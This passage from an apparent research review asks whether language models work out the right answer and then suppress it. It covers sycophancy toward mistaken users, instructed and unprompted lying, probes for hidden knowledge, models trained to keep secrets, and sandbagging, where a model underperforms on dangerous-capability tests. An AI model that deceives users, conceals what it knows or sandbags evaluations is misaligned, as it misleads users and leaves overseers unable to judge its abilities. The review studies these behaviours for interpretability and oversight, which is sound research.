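Sycophancy means agreeing with a user's stated view even when it is wrong. Wang and colleagues tested seven models of about 7 billion parameters on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. They put an opinion such as "I believe the right answer is B" before each question, always naming a wrong option. On average, the models chose the user's option 63.7 per cent of the time, ranging from 46.6 to 95.1 per cent. That figure includes questions a model would have got wrong anyway, so it overstates how often the user's opinion changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

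The researchers used the logit lens to track the right answer and the user's answer through the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Neither answer led in the first ten layers, whether or not the prompt included the user's opinion. At layers 16 to 19, the right answer took the lead when the opinion was absent, and the user's answer took the lead when it was present.

Wang and colleagues call this a "structural override of learned knowledge", but they also write that, when the user states an opinion, the model "never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer". These descriptions are consistent only if "override" refers to a comparison with a run in which the user states no opinion and the model answers correctly. In the run that produces the false answer, the lens shows no correct answer for the late layers to override, so the opinion seems to prevent the correct answer from forming.

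They also propose a second stage, in which the opinion changes the model's deeper representations. As evidence, they report that the KL divergence between the predictions on the two prompts stays negligible until the late layers and peaks near layer 23, after the preferences have separated. The evidence for a separate stage is weak. Elsewhere the paper puts the peak at layer 32, the last layer. The decision score and the KL divergence also come from the same logit-lens readings. One gradual change could produce the delay between them, because the decision score magnifies small differences between the options and can shift early, while the divergence can stay small until the answer letters have appreciable probability.

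The patching results have a similar weakness. When the researchers copied the layer-32 vector from a run without the user's opinion into a run with it, agreement dropped by 36 per cent. The reverse copy raised agreement to 47 per cent, close to this model's usual rate when a user states an opinion. But layer 32 is the last layer, so its vector already contains the finished answer, as with the vectors that Churina and colleagues copied near the output. The result therefore does not show where the difference arose.

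### Where the opinion enters

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) provides a better causal test. It uses only science questions that a model answered correctly on its own but incorrectly after the user gave an opinion, so lack of knowledge can't explain the wrong answers. In the main results, which are for Llama-3.1-8B, the logit lens showed all four options near 25 per cent through layer 16, whether or not the user had stated an opinion. The right answer then rose when the user had stated no opinion, but when the user had stated one, the user's answer rose without the right answer leading at any intermediate layer.

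To look for information that the lens could not show, Chen and colleagues took the vector at the last position of the plain run and copied it, one layer at a time, into two other runs. One contained the user's opinion. The other contained no opinion but swapped the letters of two options, so that the correct letter changed from D to B, for example. They measured how far each copy restored the plain run's answer:

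$$R_\ell = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}(\ell) - \Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the logit of the plain run's answer minus the logit of the other run's answer, and the target is the run that receives the vector. If $\Delta$ is 4 in the plain run, −2 in the target and 1 after the copy, then $R_\ell$ is 0.5, so the copy has removed half the difference between the two runs.

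In the run with swapped letters, $R_\ell$ stayed near zero until layer 17 and then jumped. In the run with the opinion, $R_\ell$ started to rise around layer 12. The opinion therefore reaches the last position several layers before any answer does. Chen and colleagues conclude that the opinion biases the model's later retrieval of an answer from the list of options, so that it retrieves the user's option instead of the right one.

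They traced the opinion to a set of early attention heads. Probes on these heads' outputs identified the user's answer well but not the correct one. Disabling a few of the heads removed most of the sycophancy in Llama and barely reduced its accuracy on plain questions. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the signal was spread over more heads. Unlike the false induction heads that copy wrong labels, these heads do not seem to copy words. When the user described hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element" without naming it, eight of the ten most influential early heads were the same as when the user named it.

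When researchers disable these heads, the model gives the right answer again. The heads carry information about the user's opinion, and without them the model behaves much as if the user had not given one, so the return of the right answer is not evidence of suppression.

The result was closer to suppression when the user expressed doubt without naming an answer. The model first answered correctly, the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and the model switched to a wrong answer. Only four of the ten most influential early heads were also in the top ten when the user named an answer. Several of the others strongly encoded the original, correct answer. Replacing a head's output with its output from before the pushback helped restore that answer, so Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress it.

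Here the correct answer does come first, but in the conversation rather than in an earlier layer, because the model has already given it when the user objects. The heads may lower the probability of whatever answer the model has just given, right or wrong, because the user has doubted it. That would be good behavior when the first answer was wrong. Repeating the experiment with wrong first answers would help to show whether the heads work this way.

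### Sycophancy in written reasoning

In these experiments, the models had to answer immediately. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared direct answers with answers that follow written reasoning. It counted a response as sycophantic when the model dropped the answer it had given to a neutral prompt and adopted one suggested by either the user or "a Stanford professor". The table shows the percentage of factual questions on which each model switched to the suggested wrong answer, among those it had first answered correctly.

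| | User, direct answer | User, with reasoning | Professor, direct answer | Professor, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8 | 17 | 16 | 25 |
| o3-mini | 5 | 1 | 22 | 12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 32 | 24 | 77 | 44 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | 14 | 50 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51 | 25 | 51 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38 | 8 | 84 | 21 |

Reasoning increased sycophancy in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reduced it in every other model. When the models answered directly, the professor had more influence than the user on every model except Llama. Wang and colleagues found the opposite. Describing an expert in the third person, instead of having the expert speak in the first person, lowered agreement by 13.6 percentage points on average. The two studies worded their prompts differently, and their results may not hold for other wordings.

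Feng and colleagues then applied a tuned lens to the three open models, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. At each layer they subtracted the logit of the suggested answer from that of the original answer. On neutral prompts the difference stayed near zero through the early and middle layers, then rose sharply in favour of the original. When the prompt contained a suggestion, the final layers leaned towards it before the model had written anything. They leaned less when the prompt asked for reasoning first, but that comparison is hard to interpret because a reasoned reply normally begins with an explanation, so its first token would be neither of the two answers being compared.

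The researchers also took readings at ten points along the written reasoning. When the model was sycophantic both with and without reasoning, its preference for the suggested answer grew as it wrote. When only the reasoned answer was sycophantic, the original answer led at the start and gradually lost its lead. When reasoning corrected a sycophantic answer, the preference shifted away from the suggestion. Some of this pattern was guaranteed because the researchers sorted the runs by their final answers. Still, the readings suggest that these models' answers were often not fixed before they began to write.

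The runs in which reasoning led the model into agreement come closest to "truth first", but the change happened over many tokens, each produced by a separate pass through all the layers. A reader may be able to see the change in the text, without a lens. In sycophantic reasoning about factual questions, the most common flaw was an abrupt switch, in which the text supported another answer, or none, and then concluded with the one the user had suggested. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) looks for the sentences that commit a reasoning model to a user's mistake. Probes detected such sentences with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 74 to 85 per cent.

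### Truth and its negation

Lying on instruction is better evidence that a model computes the truth first than agreeing with a mistaken user is. In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) asked Llama-2-70B-chat whether simple statements were true or false. It was right more than 95 per cent of the time with their best honest prompts, but often less than 5 per cent with their best lying prompts. Guessing would score about 50 per cent, so to score that low the model must have been using the right answers.

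Campbell and colleagues trained probes to tell true statements from false ones on runs where the model was prompted to be honest, then tested them on runs where it was prompted to lie. Up to about layer 23, many of the probes still worked, some with 90 per cent accuracy. In later layers, accuracy fell as low as 10 per cent, so the least accurate probes usually labelled true statements false and false statements true. The researchers suggest that the model first estimates whether the statement is true, then negates the result at around layers 19 to 23.

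This matches "truth first, then override", but the reversal is over before a third of the model's 80 layers have run, which is too early to count as a late flip.

The later layers may still encode the true answer despite this reversal. In honest runs, the correct answer and the model's answer are the same, so a probe trained on those runs could be tracking either. In the later layers of a lying run, the probe may be reading the word the model is about to output. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes this objection and reports the same pattern in its own experiments. Its probes, trained on honest runs, read the true answer in the middle layers and reversed only later. It recommends training such probes on lying runs as well. *Representations in Motion* (2026) describes the change during a lie as a gradual rotation, across layers, of the direction that separates true statements from false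 ones.

Patching supports Campbell and colleagues' identification of the layers involved in lying. When they copied attention outputs from honest runs into lying runs at layers 19 to 23, accuracy rose from 2 to 63 per cent. Copying the outputs of only 46 selected heads raised it to 83 per cent on the science facts used to choose those heads. With the same prompts, accuracy on other topics ranged from 40 per cent for inventions to 72 per cent for companies. The heads clearly matter for lying, but they could be transmitting the instruction to lie, performing the negation, or both.

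In 2024, researchers applied the logit lens to Zephyr-7B and other small models as they completed statements truthfully or falsely on instruction. When a model told the truth, its intermediate predictions approached the final one in earlier layers, and it gave the chosen word a higher probability. This resembles the finding that lying takes people more effort. But the researchers thought most of the effect arose simply because a question usually has many more false answers than true ones. A model lying about Australia's capital could be slow to settle on "Sydney", "Melbourne" or "Perth" even if "Canberra" had never been its top prediction, so slow settling is not evidence that the model predicted the truth first.

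### Rehearsing a lie

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, used the logit lens to watch Llama-3.1-8B choose a lie. The prompt told the model to deceive the user and then asked for the capital of Australia. In chat models, a few template tokens between the user's question and the reply mark the end of one turn and the start of the next, and carry no content of their own. In the later layers at these tokens, the lens showed possible lies such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne". Huan and colleagues call this rehearsal.

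At the question mark, which comes after the instruction to lie, the late layers confidently predicted the true answer, "Canberra". Two tokens later, the lens showed "New York", "Sydney" and "Perth", with less confidence. At the last position, the model predicted "Melbourne". The truth therefore appeared before the lie across positions in the text, but the example does not show "Canberra" leading in the middle layers at the position where the model gave its answer.

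The trajectory does contain a late flip away from the truth. At the question mark, the last layer replaced "Canberra" with the marker that ends the user's turn. That marker is the next token in the template, and the same flips occur when the model answers honestly, so this flip is not evidence of suppression, though it could look like it from the trajectory alone.

Huan and colleagues got stronger evidence by zeroing parts of the network. When they zeroed the MLPs at the template tokens in windows of five layers, within roughly the first 15, the model lied much less and often told the truth instead. This had far less effect when the model was answering honestly. By blocking attention, they found that information from the subject of the question reaches the template tokens at around layer 10, and information from the words about lying reaches them at around layers 11 and 12. Information then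 moves from these tokens to the last position at around layer 13.

They also searched for the attention heads whose removal did most to prevent lying, using questions that the model nearly always answered correctly under normal conditions and incorrectly when told to lie. After they zeroed 12 of the model's 1,024 heads, its error rate when told to lie fell to about its normal rate, which they call the hallucination rate. The model evidently still had access to the right answers, and withholding them depended on a small part of the network.

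Like the heads that carry a user's opinion, these heads may pass on the instruction to lie rather than override a finished answer. A model that cannot pass on that instruction will answer the question normally. The experiments give good support to premise 2, that the model uses what researchers read, because interfering with the traced route changes the answer. They give much less support to premise 3, that the late change is suppression.

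### Heads shared by sycophancy and lying

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, makes the stronger claim that a sycophantic model registers the user's error and still agrees. The main evidence is that the same attention heads are active in sycophancy and lying across twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

Pandey scores each head by how differently it behaves on two sets of prompts:

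$$w_h = \lVert W_O^{h}\,(\bar v_h^{+} - \bar v_h^{-}) \rVert$$

Here $\bar v_h^{+}$ and $\bar v_h^{-}$ are the head's average values on the two sets, and $W_O^{h}$ is the matrix that writes them into the residual stream. For sycophancy, the user states an answer and asks "Am I correct?", and the answer is wrong in one set and right in the other. A second comparison, which Pandey labels "factual lying", only requires the model to judge whether a statement is true or false, so the model tells no lie.

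Both comparisons measure how a head responds to a false claim, whatever the model then replies, so it is not surprising that they shared 40 to 87 per cent of their top heads. Chen and colleagues similarly object that heads found by comparing correct with incorrect opinions probably reflect truthfulness, not the influence of the opinion.

Pandey told seven models either to lie by asserting a given falsehood or to answer truthfully. The resulting ranking of all attention heads correlated with the ranking for sycophancy at 0.73 to 0.93. The overlap among the top heads was smaller, at 25 to 74 per cent. A correlation over all heads can be high partly because some heads write large vectors on almost any task and others write very little.

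In Gemma-2-2B, 6 of the top 15 heads for sycophancy were also in the top 15 for instructed lying. The overlap was almost as large, at 5 of 15, when Pandey compared sycophancy with a control task that required no judgement of correctness. The evidence from Qwen3-8B is much more convincing, since sycophancy and instructed lying shared 25 of their top 34 heads.

Pandey also tested for sharing causally, by patching individual connections between heads, and from heads to the output, and measuring how much each one affected the result. In Gemma-2-2B and in Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, the effects on sycophancy, statement judging and instructed lying had correlations above 0.97. These two models, at least, seem to use many of the same connections for all three.

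The same attention heads can carry different information in different tasks. Pandey found that many of the same heads were involved when the content was a contested opinion with no right answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, but they wrote in a direction almost perpendicular to the one for factual correctness. The overlap also doesn't show what the heads are being used for, because a head that helps judge whether a claim is false could help a model correct a user, agree insincerely or lie on request.

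Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophantic agreement from 28 to 81 per cent, but accuracy on true-or-false statements barely changed, from 69 to 70 per cent. The heads evidently help that model resist a mistaken user. In Qwen3-8B, silencing them instead lowered agreement by 61 percentage points. Accuracy on the statements was also unchanged, but it was 50 per cent to begin with, the level expected from guessing.

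Evidence that a model registers a user's error while agreeing has to come from runs in which it agrees. Gemma-2-2B disagreed with the mistaken user in most cases, so its average response to wrong opinions mainly describes runs without sycophancy. Qwen3-8B provides better evidence because it agreed with the mistaken user every time on the test prompts. Pandey trained a probe to distinguish wrong opinions from right ones in this model, then tested it on plain true and false statements. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.85, meaning it would score a random false statement above a random true one 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model's activations thus seem to have distinguished true claims from false ones even though its replies to users did not.

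That supports hidden knowledge, but more evidence is needed to show that the model overrides a correct answer. Pandey looked for an override with the logit lens, subtracting the average reading in sycophantic runs from the average in runs where the model correctly disagreed. In Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, this difference peaked before the final layer, exceeding its final value by 127 and 89 per cent respectively. Llama-3.1-70B had no earlier peak. Pandey interprets the peak as a correct answer that the model later overrides. But changes in either group of runs can produce a peak, so it need not mean that the sycophantic runs ever favoured the right answer.

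The effects of further training also count against treating shared heads as a sign of deception, because the overlap changed little when sycophancy fell sharply. Llama-3.1-70B agreed with mistaken users 39 per cent of the time, and its successor, Llama-3.3-70B, did so only 3.5 per cent of the time. Of the top 72 heads for each task, sycophancy and statement judging shared 57 in the older model and 51 in the newer one.

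### From instructed to unprompted lies

Lies on request are convenient to study because researchers know when they occur. But a user who asks for a lie, as in the question about Australia, knows the answer will be false. The model is following an instruction and isn't deceiving anyone, so these experiments cannot on their own support premise 4, that suppression marks deception. They could help support it if instructed and unprompted lies had the same internal mechanism.

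*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two kinds of deception in Llama-3.1-70B. The unprompted scenarios gave the model an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so. In one, the model compiled a factory's safety logs and received information that reporting an injury would bring a stop-work order and heavy fines. A user then asked about the injury. Another language model rated the honesty of the replies, and Luikham checked 120 of the ratings by hand.

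The internal directions that separated deceptive from honest replies were partly the same for instructed and unprompted lies. At layer 35, their cosine similarity was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, where 1 would mean identical directions and chance would give about 0.01. Adding the direction for instructed fabrication to the model's activations in the unprompted scenarios raised the average fabrication score from 6 to 85 out of 100, so the two kinds of lie share something that affects behaviour.

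Probes trained on instructed lies detected unprompted lies less well than the reverse. A probe trained on unprompted deception detected instructed deception with 98 per cent balanced accuracy, while the best probe trained on instructed deception reached 89 per cent on the unprompted kind. When probes trained on instructed replies classified unprompted replies as fabrications, omissions or honest, they correctly identified only 16 per cent of the fabrications and 39 per cent of the omissions. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector separated instructed lies from truthful replies almost perfectly but flagged only 9 per cent of unprompted lies in a model with 8 billion parameters and 2 per cent in one with 70 billion, though many of these lies were subtle.

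Researchers usually read intermediate predictions at the last token before the reply. Luikham found that, at that position, probes trained on the unprompted scenarios could barely predict whether the reply would be deceptive, with a balanced accuracy of 53 per cent. The directions for instructed and unprompted deception were also almost unrelated there. Directions taken from this position still steered the model best, so it does carry some information. But in these longer replies, whether the model deceives may not be determined until it has started writing, so a reading taken beforehand might contain no truthful answer for the reply to contradict.

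## Knowledge a model holds but does not state

An intermediate prediction shows what a model may be about to output, but a model can also hold knowledge that never comes close to appearing in its output. Researchers can test for such knowledge by supplying candidate answers and checking whether the model's activations separate correct from incorrect ones. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) bases a formal definition of hidden knowledge on this test.

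### Ranking answers from inside and outside

Take a question $q$ and the set $\Omega$ of all pairs made up of a correct answer $a$ and a plausible wrong answer $\tilde a$. A scoring function $S$ uses the model to give each answer a number. The model's knowledge according to $S$ is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher number:

$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big]$$

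The term in the sum is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. A scoring function is external if it uses only the model's output probabilities, and internal if it can also use activations. A model has hidden knowledge of $n$ facts if some internal function $T$ beats every external function by more than a margin $\Delta$, which rules out chance differences:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_i(T) \;>\; \max_{S\,\in\,\text{external}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_i(S) + \Delta$$

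One of the questions was which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma-2-9B's candidate answers included two correct ones and four wrong ones, which gives eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The probability of generating each answer ranked three pairs correctly, and asking the model whether each answer was correct ranked five correctly. A linear probe on the activations ranked all eight correctly. This counts as perfect knowledge because the measure depends only on the order of the scores, even though the probe gave "Volvo" a 0.080 probability of being correct and "BMW Group" 0.065.

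Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, added the correct one if it was missing, and used another language model to grade them all. They compared the probe with three external scores: the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability that the model calls a proposed answer correct.

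The probe outperformed the best external score in all 12 combinations of model and subject, by a relative average of 40 per cent. For example, if the best external score ranked 50 per cent of pairs correctly, a probe with a 40 per cent advantage would rank 70 per cent correctly. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. For 7.2 per cent of questions, the probe ranked every pair correctly even though none of the 1,000 sampled answers was right and the model gave the correct answer a probability below 1 per cent.

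The practical gain was smaller. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised average accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent, while choosing the most probable answer gave 22.3 per cent.

### What the trained scorer may add

The probe was the only one of the four scores that was trained, so part of its lead could come from what it learned in training rather than from what the model knows. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 questions that the model answered correctly, using the model's answer as the positive example and a wrong answer, sampled with extra randomness, as the negative one. They kept the training and test facts separate, so the probe can't have memorised the test answers.

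However, the probe may have learned how a correct answer is worded. Every positive example exactly matched the wording in the database behind the questions, while the negative examples came from sampling that can produce odd phrasing. The correct answers that the researchers added to the test also came from this database, so a probe that scored its wording higher would tend to rank them first, inflating the 7.2 per cent figure in particular. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) shows that such cues can matter: when models wrote their own conclusions to logic problems, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did.

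The training set has another weakness, though it probably did not create the gap. The model had answered every training question correctly, so the probe could have learned to recognise the model's output rather than the correct answer. *The Truth Was Never Gone* raises the same objection to probes trained on honest runs. But a probe that had learned only to recognise the output would have ranked the answers much as the output probabilities did, and this probe ranked them better.

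It is also unclear how much of what a probe detects is specific to the model being probed. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. Probes on a different model's activations mostly did about as well as probes on the model's own, partly because the models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions. On questions where two models differed, using the model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5 per cent for facts and none for mathematics. Some of what a probe detects seems to come from the model's own memory, but much of it is information about the question that other models also represent. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on different tasks have little in common and transfer poorly, so a probe's success on questions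 about spouses and record labels need not reflect a general representation of truth.

The definition requires the probe to beat every possible function of the model's outputs, and *Inside-Out* tested three. The best of these, P(True), had the model reply "A" for correct or "B" for incorrect. Villuri and colleagues found that arbitrary letters can badly distort this kind of score. When the possible replies were "YES" and "NO", Qwen3-4B's output scores separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.98. When the replies were letters, the AUROC fell to 0.03 in one of the two orders tested, an almost complete reversal. Using words instead of letters might therefore have narrowed the gap in *Inside-Out*.

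Researchers can find some evidence of unexpressed knowledge without training a scorer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that writing out reasoning helped models recover 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with 5 to 15 per cent of facts they had not encoded. This looks like ordinary difficulty with recall and gives no reason to suspect concealment.

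### When a probe and an answer disagree

Earlier work had sometimes compared disagreement between a probe and a model's answer to lying. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, checked how often that comparison fits. They used GPT2-XL and GPT-J, by now very old models, and sorted disagreements into three classes:

- Confabulation: the model is confident of a wrong answer, and the probe is uncertain.
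- Heterogeneity: the model and the probe do well on different questions.
- "Deception": the probe is confidently right, and the model is confidently wrong. The quotation marks are theirs, and they make no claim about intent.

"Deception" was common only on CREAK, a set of true and false statements, where the probes also made many errors. On yes-or-no questions and science questions, confident contradictions were rare, and most of the disagreement came from confabulation and heterogeneity. The model was right when the probe was wrong nearly as often as the probe was right when the model was wrong. On the science questions, GPT-J's answers were 84.1 per cent accurate and the probe's were 88.6 per cent accurate, but a weighted average of the two reached 90.5 per cent, so GPT-J's answers contained correct information that the probe had missed.

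The CREAK result is weak evidence of anything like lying, because GPT-J's answers on that dataset were 50.4 per cent accurate, no better than guessing. A model that confidently answered "true" to everything would be wrong about half the time, and many of those errors would count as "deception". Liu and colleagues think a better prompt would probably change this result substantially. Training examples also explain part of the probes' lead. When the researchers trained GPT2-XL itself on correct answers, it beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on science questions and 4.0 on CREAK, but trailed it by 1.7 points on yes-or-no questions.

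Villuri and colleagues asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model always answered "YES". A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. Some of that performance came from wording alone, since a probe still reached 0.817 when the researchers removed the premises.

Most of the information was also present in the output. Let $m$ be the logit of "YES" minus the logit of "NO". The model answers "YES" whenever $m > 0$. It did so on every question, but $m$ tended to be larger for valid conclusions, and $m$ alone had an AUROC of 0.887. Raising the threshold from 0 to about 2.9 increased accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent, and putting four worked examples in the prompt did about as well. The probe's AUROC was 0.076 higher than that of $m$, but only 0.008 higher in the model with 8 billion parameters.

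Under the definition in *Inside-Out*, only this remaining lead could count as hidden knowledge, because $m$ is a function of the outputs. But a misplaced threshold can't explain the 40 per cent gap, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking.

### A secret word

Researchers can be more certain of what a model knows if they teach it a secret. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game modelled on Taboo. Each version gave hints about its own secret noun without saying it or confirming a correct guess. The word never appeared in the training conversations, so each model had to infer it from the hints.

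When the model whose word was "smile" gave a hint, the logit lens showed the probability of "smile" rising clearly around layers 30 to 37. Across the models, such peaks often came after words like "a" or "the", where a noun would fit. To guess the word, the researchers averaged each token's probability at layer 32 over the whole reply, excluded the tokens the model had written, and chose the token with the highest average.

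They also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Other methods needed no access to activations. In prefilling, for example, the researchers wrote the start of the reply ("My secret word is") and let the model finish it. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Method | At least one success in ten prompts | Success per prompt |
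|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial prompts | 17.5 | 2.4 |
| Prefilling before the game | 15 | 2 |
| Prefilling after three turns | 70 | 57.5 |
| Another model guesses from the hints | 95 | 54.5 |
| Logit lens, one guess | 35 | 16.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder, one guess | 35 | 12 |
| Logit lens, five guesses | 75 | 35 |
| Sparse autoencoder, five guesses | 55 | 35 |

A model that just read the hints did better than the lens, even when the lens had five guesses, so the secret was easier to infer from the outputs than from the activations.

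The task also suits a lens unusually well. Every hint depends on the word, so the model's activations are likely to represent it throughout the reply. The researchers chose single-token nouns, the only kind a lens can return. They also knew they were looking for a noun the model would not write, so they could discard most of what the lens returned.

This experiment comes closest so far to showing deliberate suppression, since the secret word gains probability in the later layers and training keeps it out of the output. The pattern does not support premise 4, that suppression marks deception, because people playing Taboo also think of the forbidden word, and the user knows that there is a secret.

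### Other kinds of secret

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) compares Taboo with two other secrets. One set of Gemma models learned from training data that the user was always male or always female. They used this in their advice but denied knowing it. A version of Llama 3.3 70B followed instructions, such as to answer in Polish or to sound extremely angry, but refused to reveal them. The instructions were written in Base64, an encoding that makes text unreadable to people.

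A smaller language model, the auditor, read a conversation along with the output of one method and guessed the secret. The researchers used ordinary prompts, such as requests for a hint, and direct demands for the secret. They tested prefilling and writing the user's turn only on direct demands. The table shows the percentage of correct guesses for Taboo and gender, and a score out of 100 for how closely the best of five guesses matched the hidden instruction.

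| | Taboo, ordinary | Taboo, direct | Gender, ordinary | Gender, direct | Instruction, ordinary | Instruction, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 42 | 1 | 52 | 50 | 24 | 13 |
| Logit lens | 84 | 4 | 68 | 66 | 19 | 21 |
| Embedding similarity | 85 | 3 | 56 | 58 | 49 | 52 |
| Autoencoder, descriptions | 62 | 1 | 85 | 87 | 20 | 26 |
| Autoencoder, tokens | 85 | 3 | 58 | 61 | 35 | 42 |
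| Prefilling | – | 4 | – | 95 | – | 96 |
| Writing the user's turn | – | 7 | – | 98 | – | 97 |

When a Taboo model gave hints, the lens doubled the auditor's success rate. Lens readings from the original Gemma model lowered that rate to 19 per cent, so the useful information came from the Taboo models. But when a user demanded the word, the lens found it only 4 per cent of the time. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse without using its secret, so its activations may often not represent the word.

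A model's activations during some refusals do contain the Taboo word, but in a form that the lens misses. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. When the other model was asked directly for the word, the trained models recovered it from the activations 21 per cent of the time, though they had never seen activations from a secret-keeping model in training. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used a method that describes activations in sentences and found that the word can also appear before the reply begins.

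The lens helped less with the user's gender, which doesn't correspond to a single word that the model is avoiding. Embedding similarity, which finds the tokens whose input vectors are most similar to an activation, sometimes returned words for both genders. Written descriptions of the autoencoder's features worked much better, perhaps because a description can name a broad theme. For the hidden instruction, which is usually a phrase, the lens lowered the auditor's score on ordinary prompts, while embedding similarity doubled it. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that embedding similarity can show concepts active at a position, whereas the lens shows predictions of the next word.

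The most effective methods for revealing both of these secrets didn't need activations. Either prefilling the model's response or having it write the user's next message almost always worked. These methods did poorly on Taboo because training had strongly suppressed one English word, and they did noticeably better when the prompt asked for the word in another language. The Taboo models may therefore have learned something closer to a ban on a token than a general policy of secrecy.

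### Concealment without hidden knowledge

Training a model to keep a secret may not resemble the way dishonesty arises in practice. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) therefore studies Qwen3 models, which their developer trained to censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models' answers on these topics are often false but occasionally correct, which suggests that the models have learned the facts.

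When the researchers asked the censored models to classify their own answers, the models identified falsehoods almost as well as an uncensored model did. Probes trained on unrelated statements were about as accurate. The models produced more true statements when they continued plain text instead of replying in a chat, though no method eliminated the false ones.

These models conceal facts in ordinary conversation, but much of that knowledge is not hidden in the sense of *Inside-Out*, because it can be identified from their outputs under a different prompt. Gemma's knowledge about the Volvo bus was hidden in that sense, since no external score tested could rank the answers correctly, but nothing suggests that the model was concealing anything.

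### Hidden knowledge and late flips

Neither case requires a late flip. The *Inside-Out* probe reads the model's activations after researchers have supplied an answer, so its success does not show that "Volvo Buses" was present in the middle layers when the model answered by itself. A lens applied to that run might show "BMW" throughout. Liu and colleagues probe the last layer, where any flip would already have happened. A lack of flips is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden knowledge or abilities, such as those of password-locked models, which perform badly unless the prompt contains a password.

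A late flip can also occur without hidden knowledge. Suppose the customer-service model in the refund case has no access to the customer's record. Its middle layers might predict "Yes" because that is the usual answer to such questions, and its last layers might change it to "No" because of the instruction to keep payouts low. The trajectory would look the same as before. The difference-in-differences comparison described earlier, with a second customer who is owed nothing, would help distinguish the two cases.

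## Deliberate underperformance on tests

Developers test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, to help decide which safeguards it needs. If the model sandbags, meaning it deliberately underperforms on these tests, they may release it with too few safeguards. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sandbagging from ordinary failure and from refusing a harmful request, because a sandbagging model has the ability and strategically suppresses it in some contexts. A developer may have induced the behaviour, or it may have emerged from what the model learned in training.

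Most research on the mechanism of sandbagging uses models that researchers have induced to sandbag, so they can be sure the models have the ability they are hiding. Some researchers prompt a model to answer badly. Others train password-locked models, which answer badly unless given the password. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, call password-locked models an imperfect proxy, because real sandbagging could come from reasoning about a goal, whereas these models need only follow a trained rule.

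A gap between a model's middle-layer predictions and its final answer could reveal sandbagging if the model first worked out the right answer and then suppressed it. There is evidence for such a mechanism in two small models, but experiments on three others point to one in which the model may never work out the right answer.

### Neurons that lower the right letter

*How Language Models Learn to Deceive* describes the clearest case of a right answer that is present inside a model but missing from its output. It studies versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-3B fine-tuned to fail multiple-choice questions when the prompt looks like an evaluation. Attention heads detect the evaluation, then MLP layers read the right answer from the residual stream and suppress it, which changes the output. Individual neurons in these MLPs specialise by letter. For example, a neuron for "B" is active when B is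 correct and lowers B's score, so information about the right answer must already have reached it.

Zeroing three of the MLP layers raised accuracy under evaluation by 79 percentage points and left performance in ordinary use intact, so the rest of the network was evidently enough to answer the questions. The neurons also worked on exam questions and prompt templates that were not in the training data. In both models the circuit is at about 69 per cent of the network's depth, around layer 18 of Gemma's 26. These results are good evidence for premises 2 and 3, that the model uses the right answer and that the later change is suppression.

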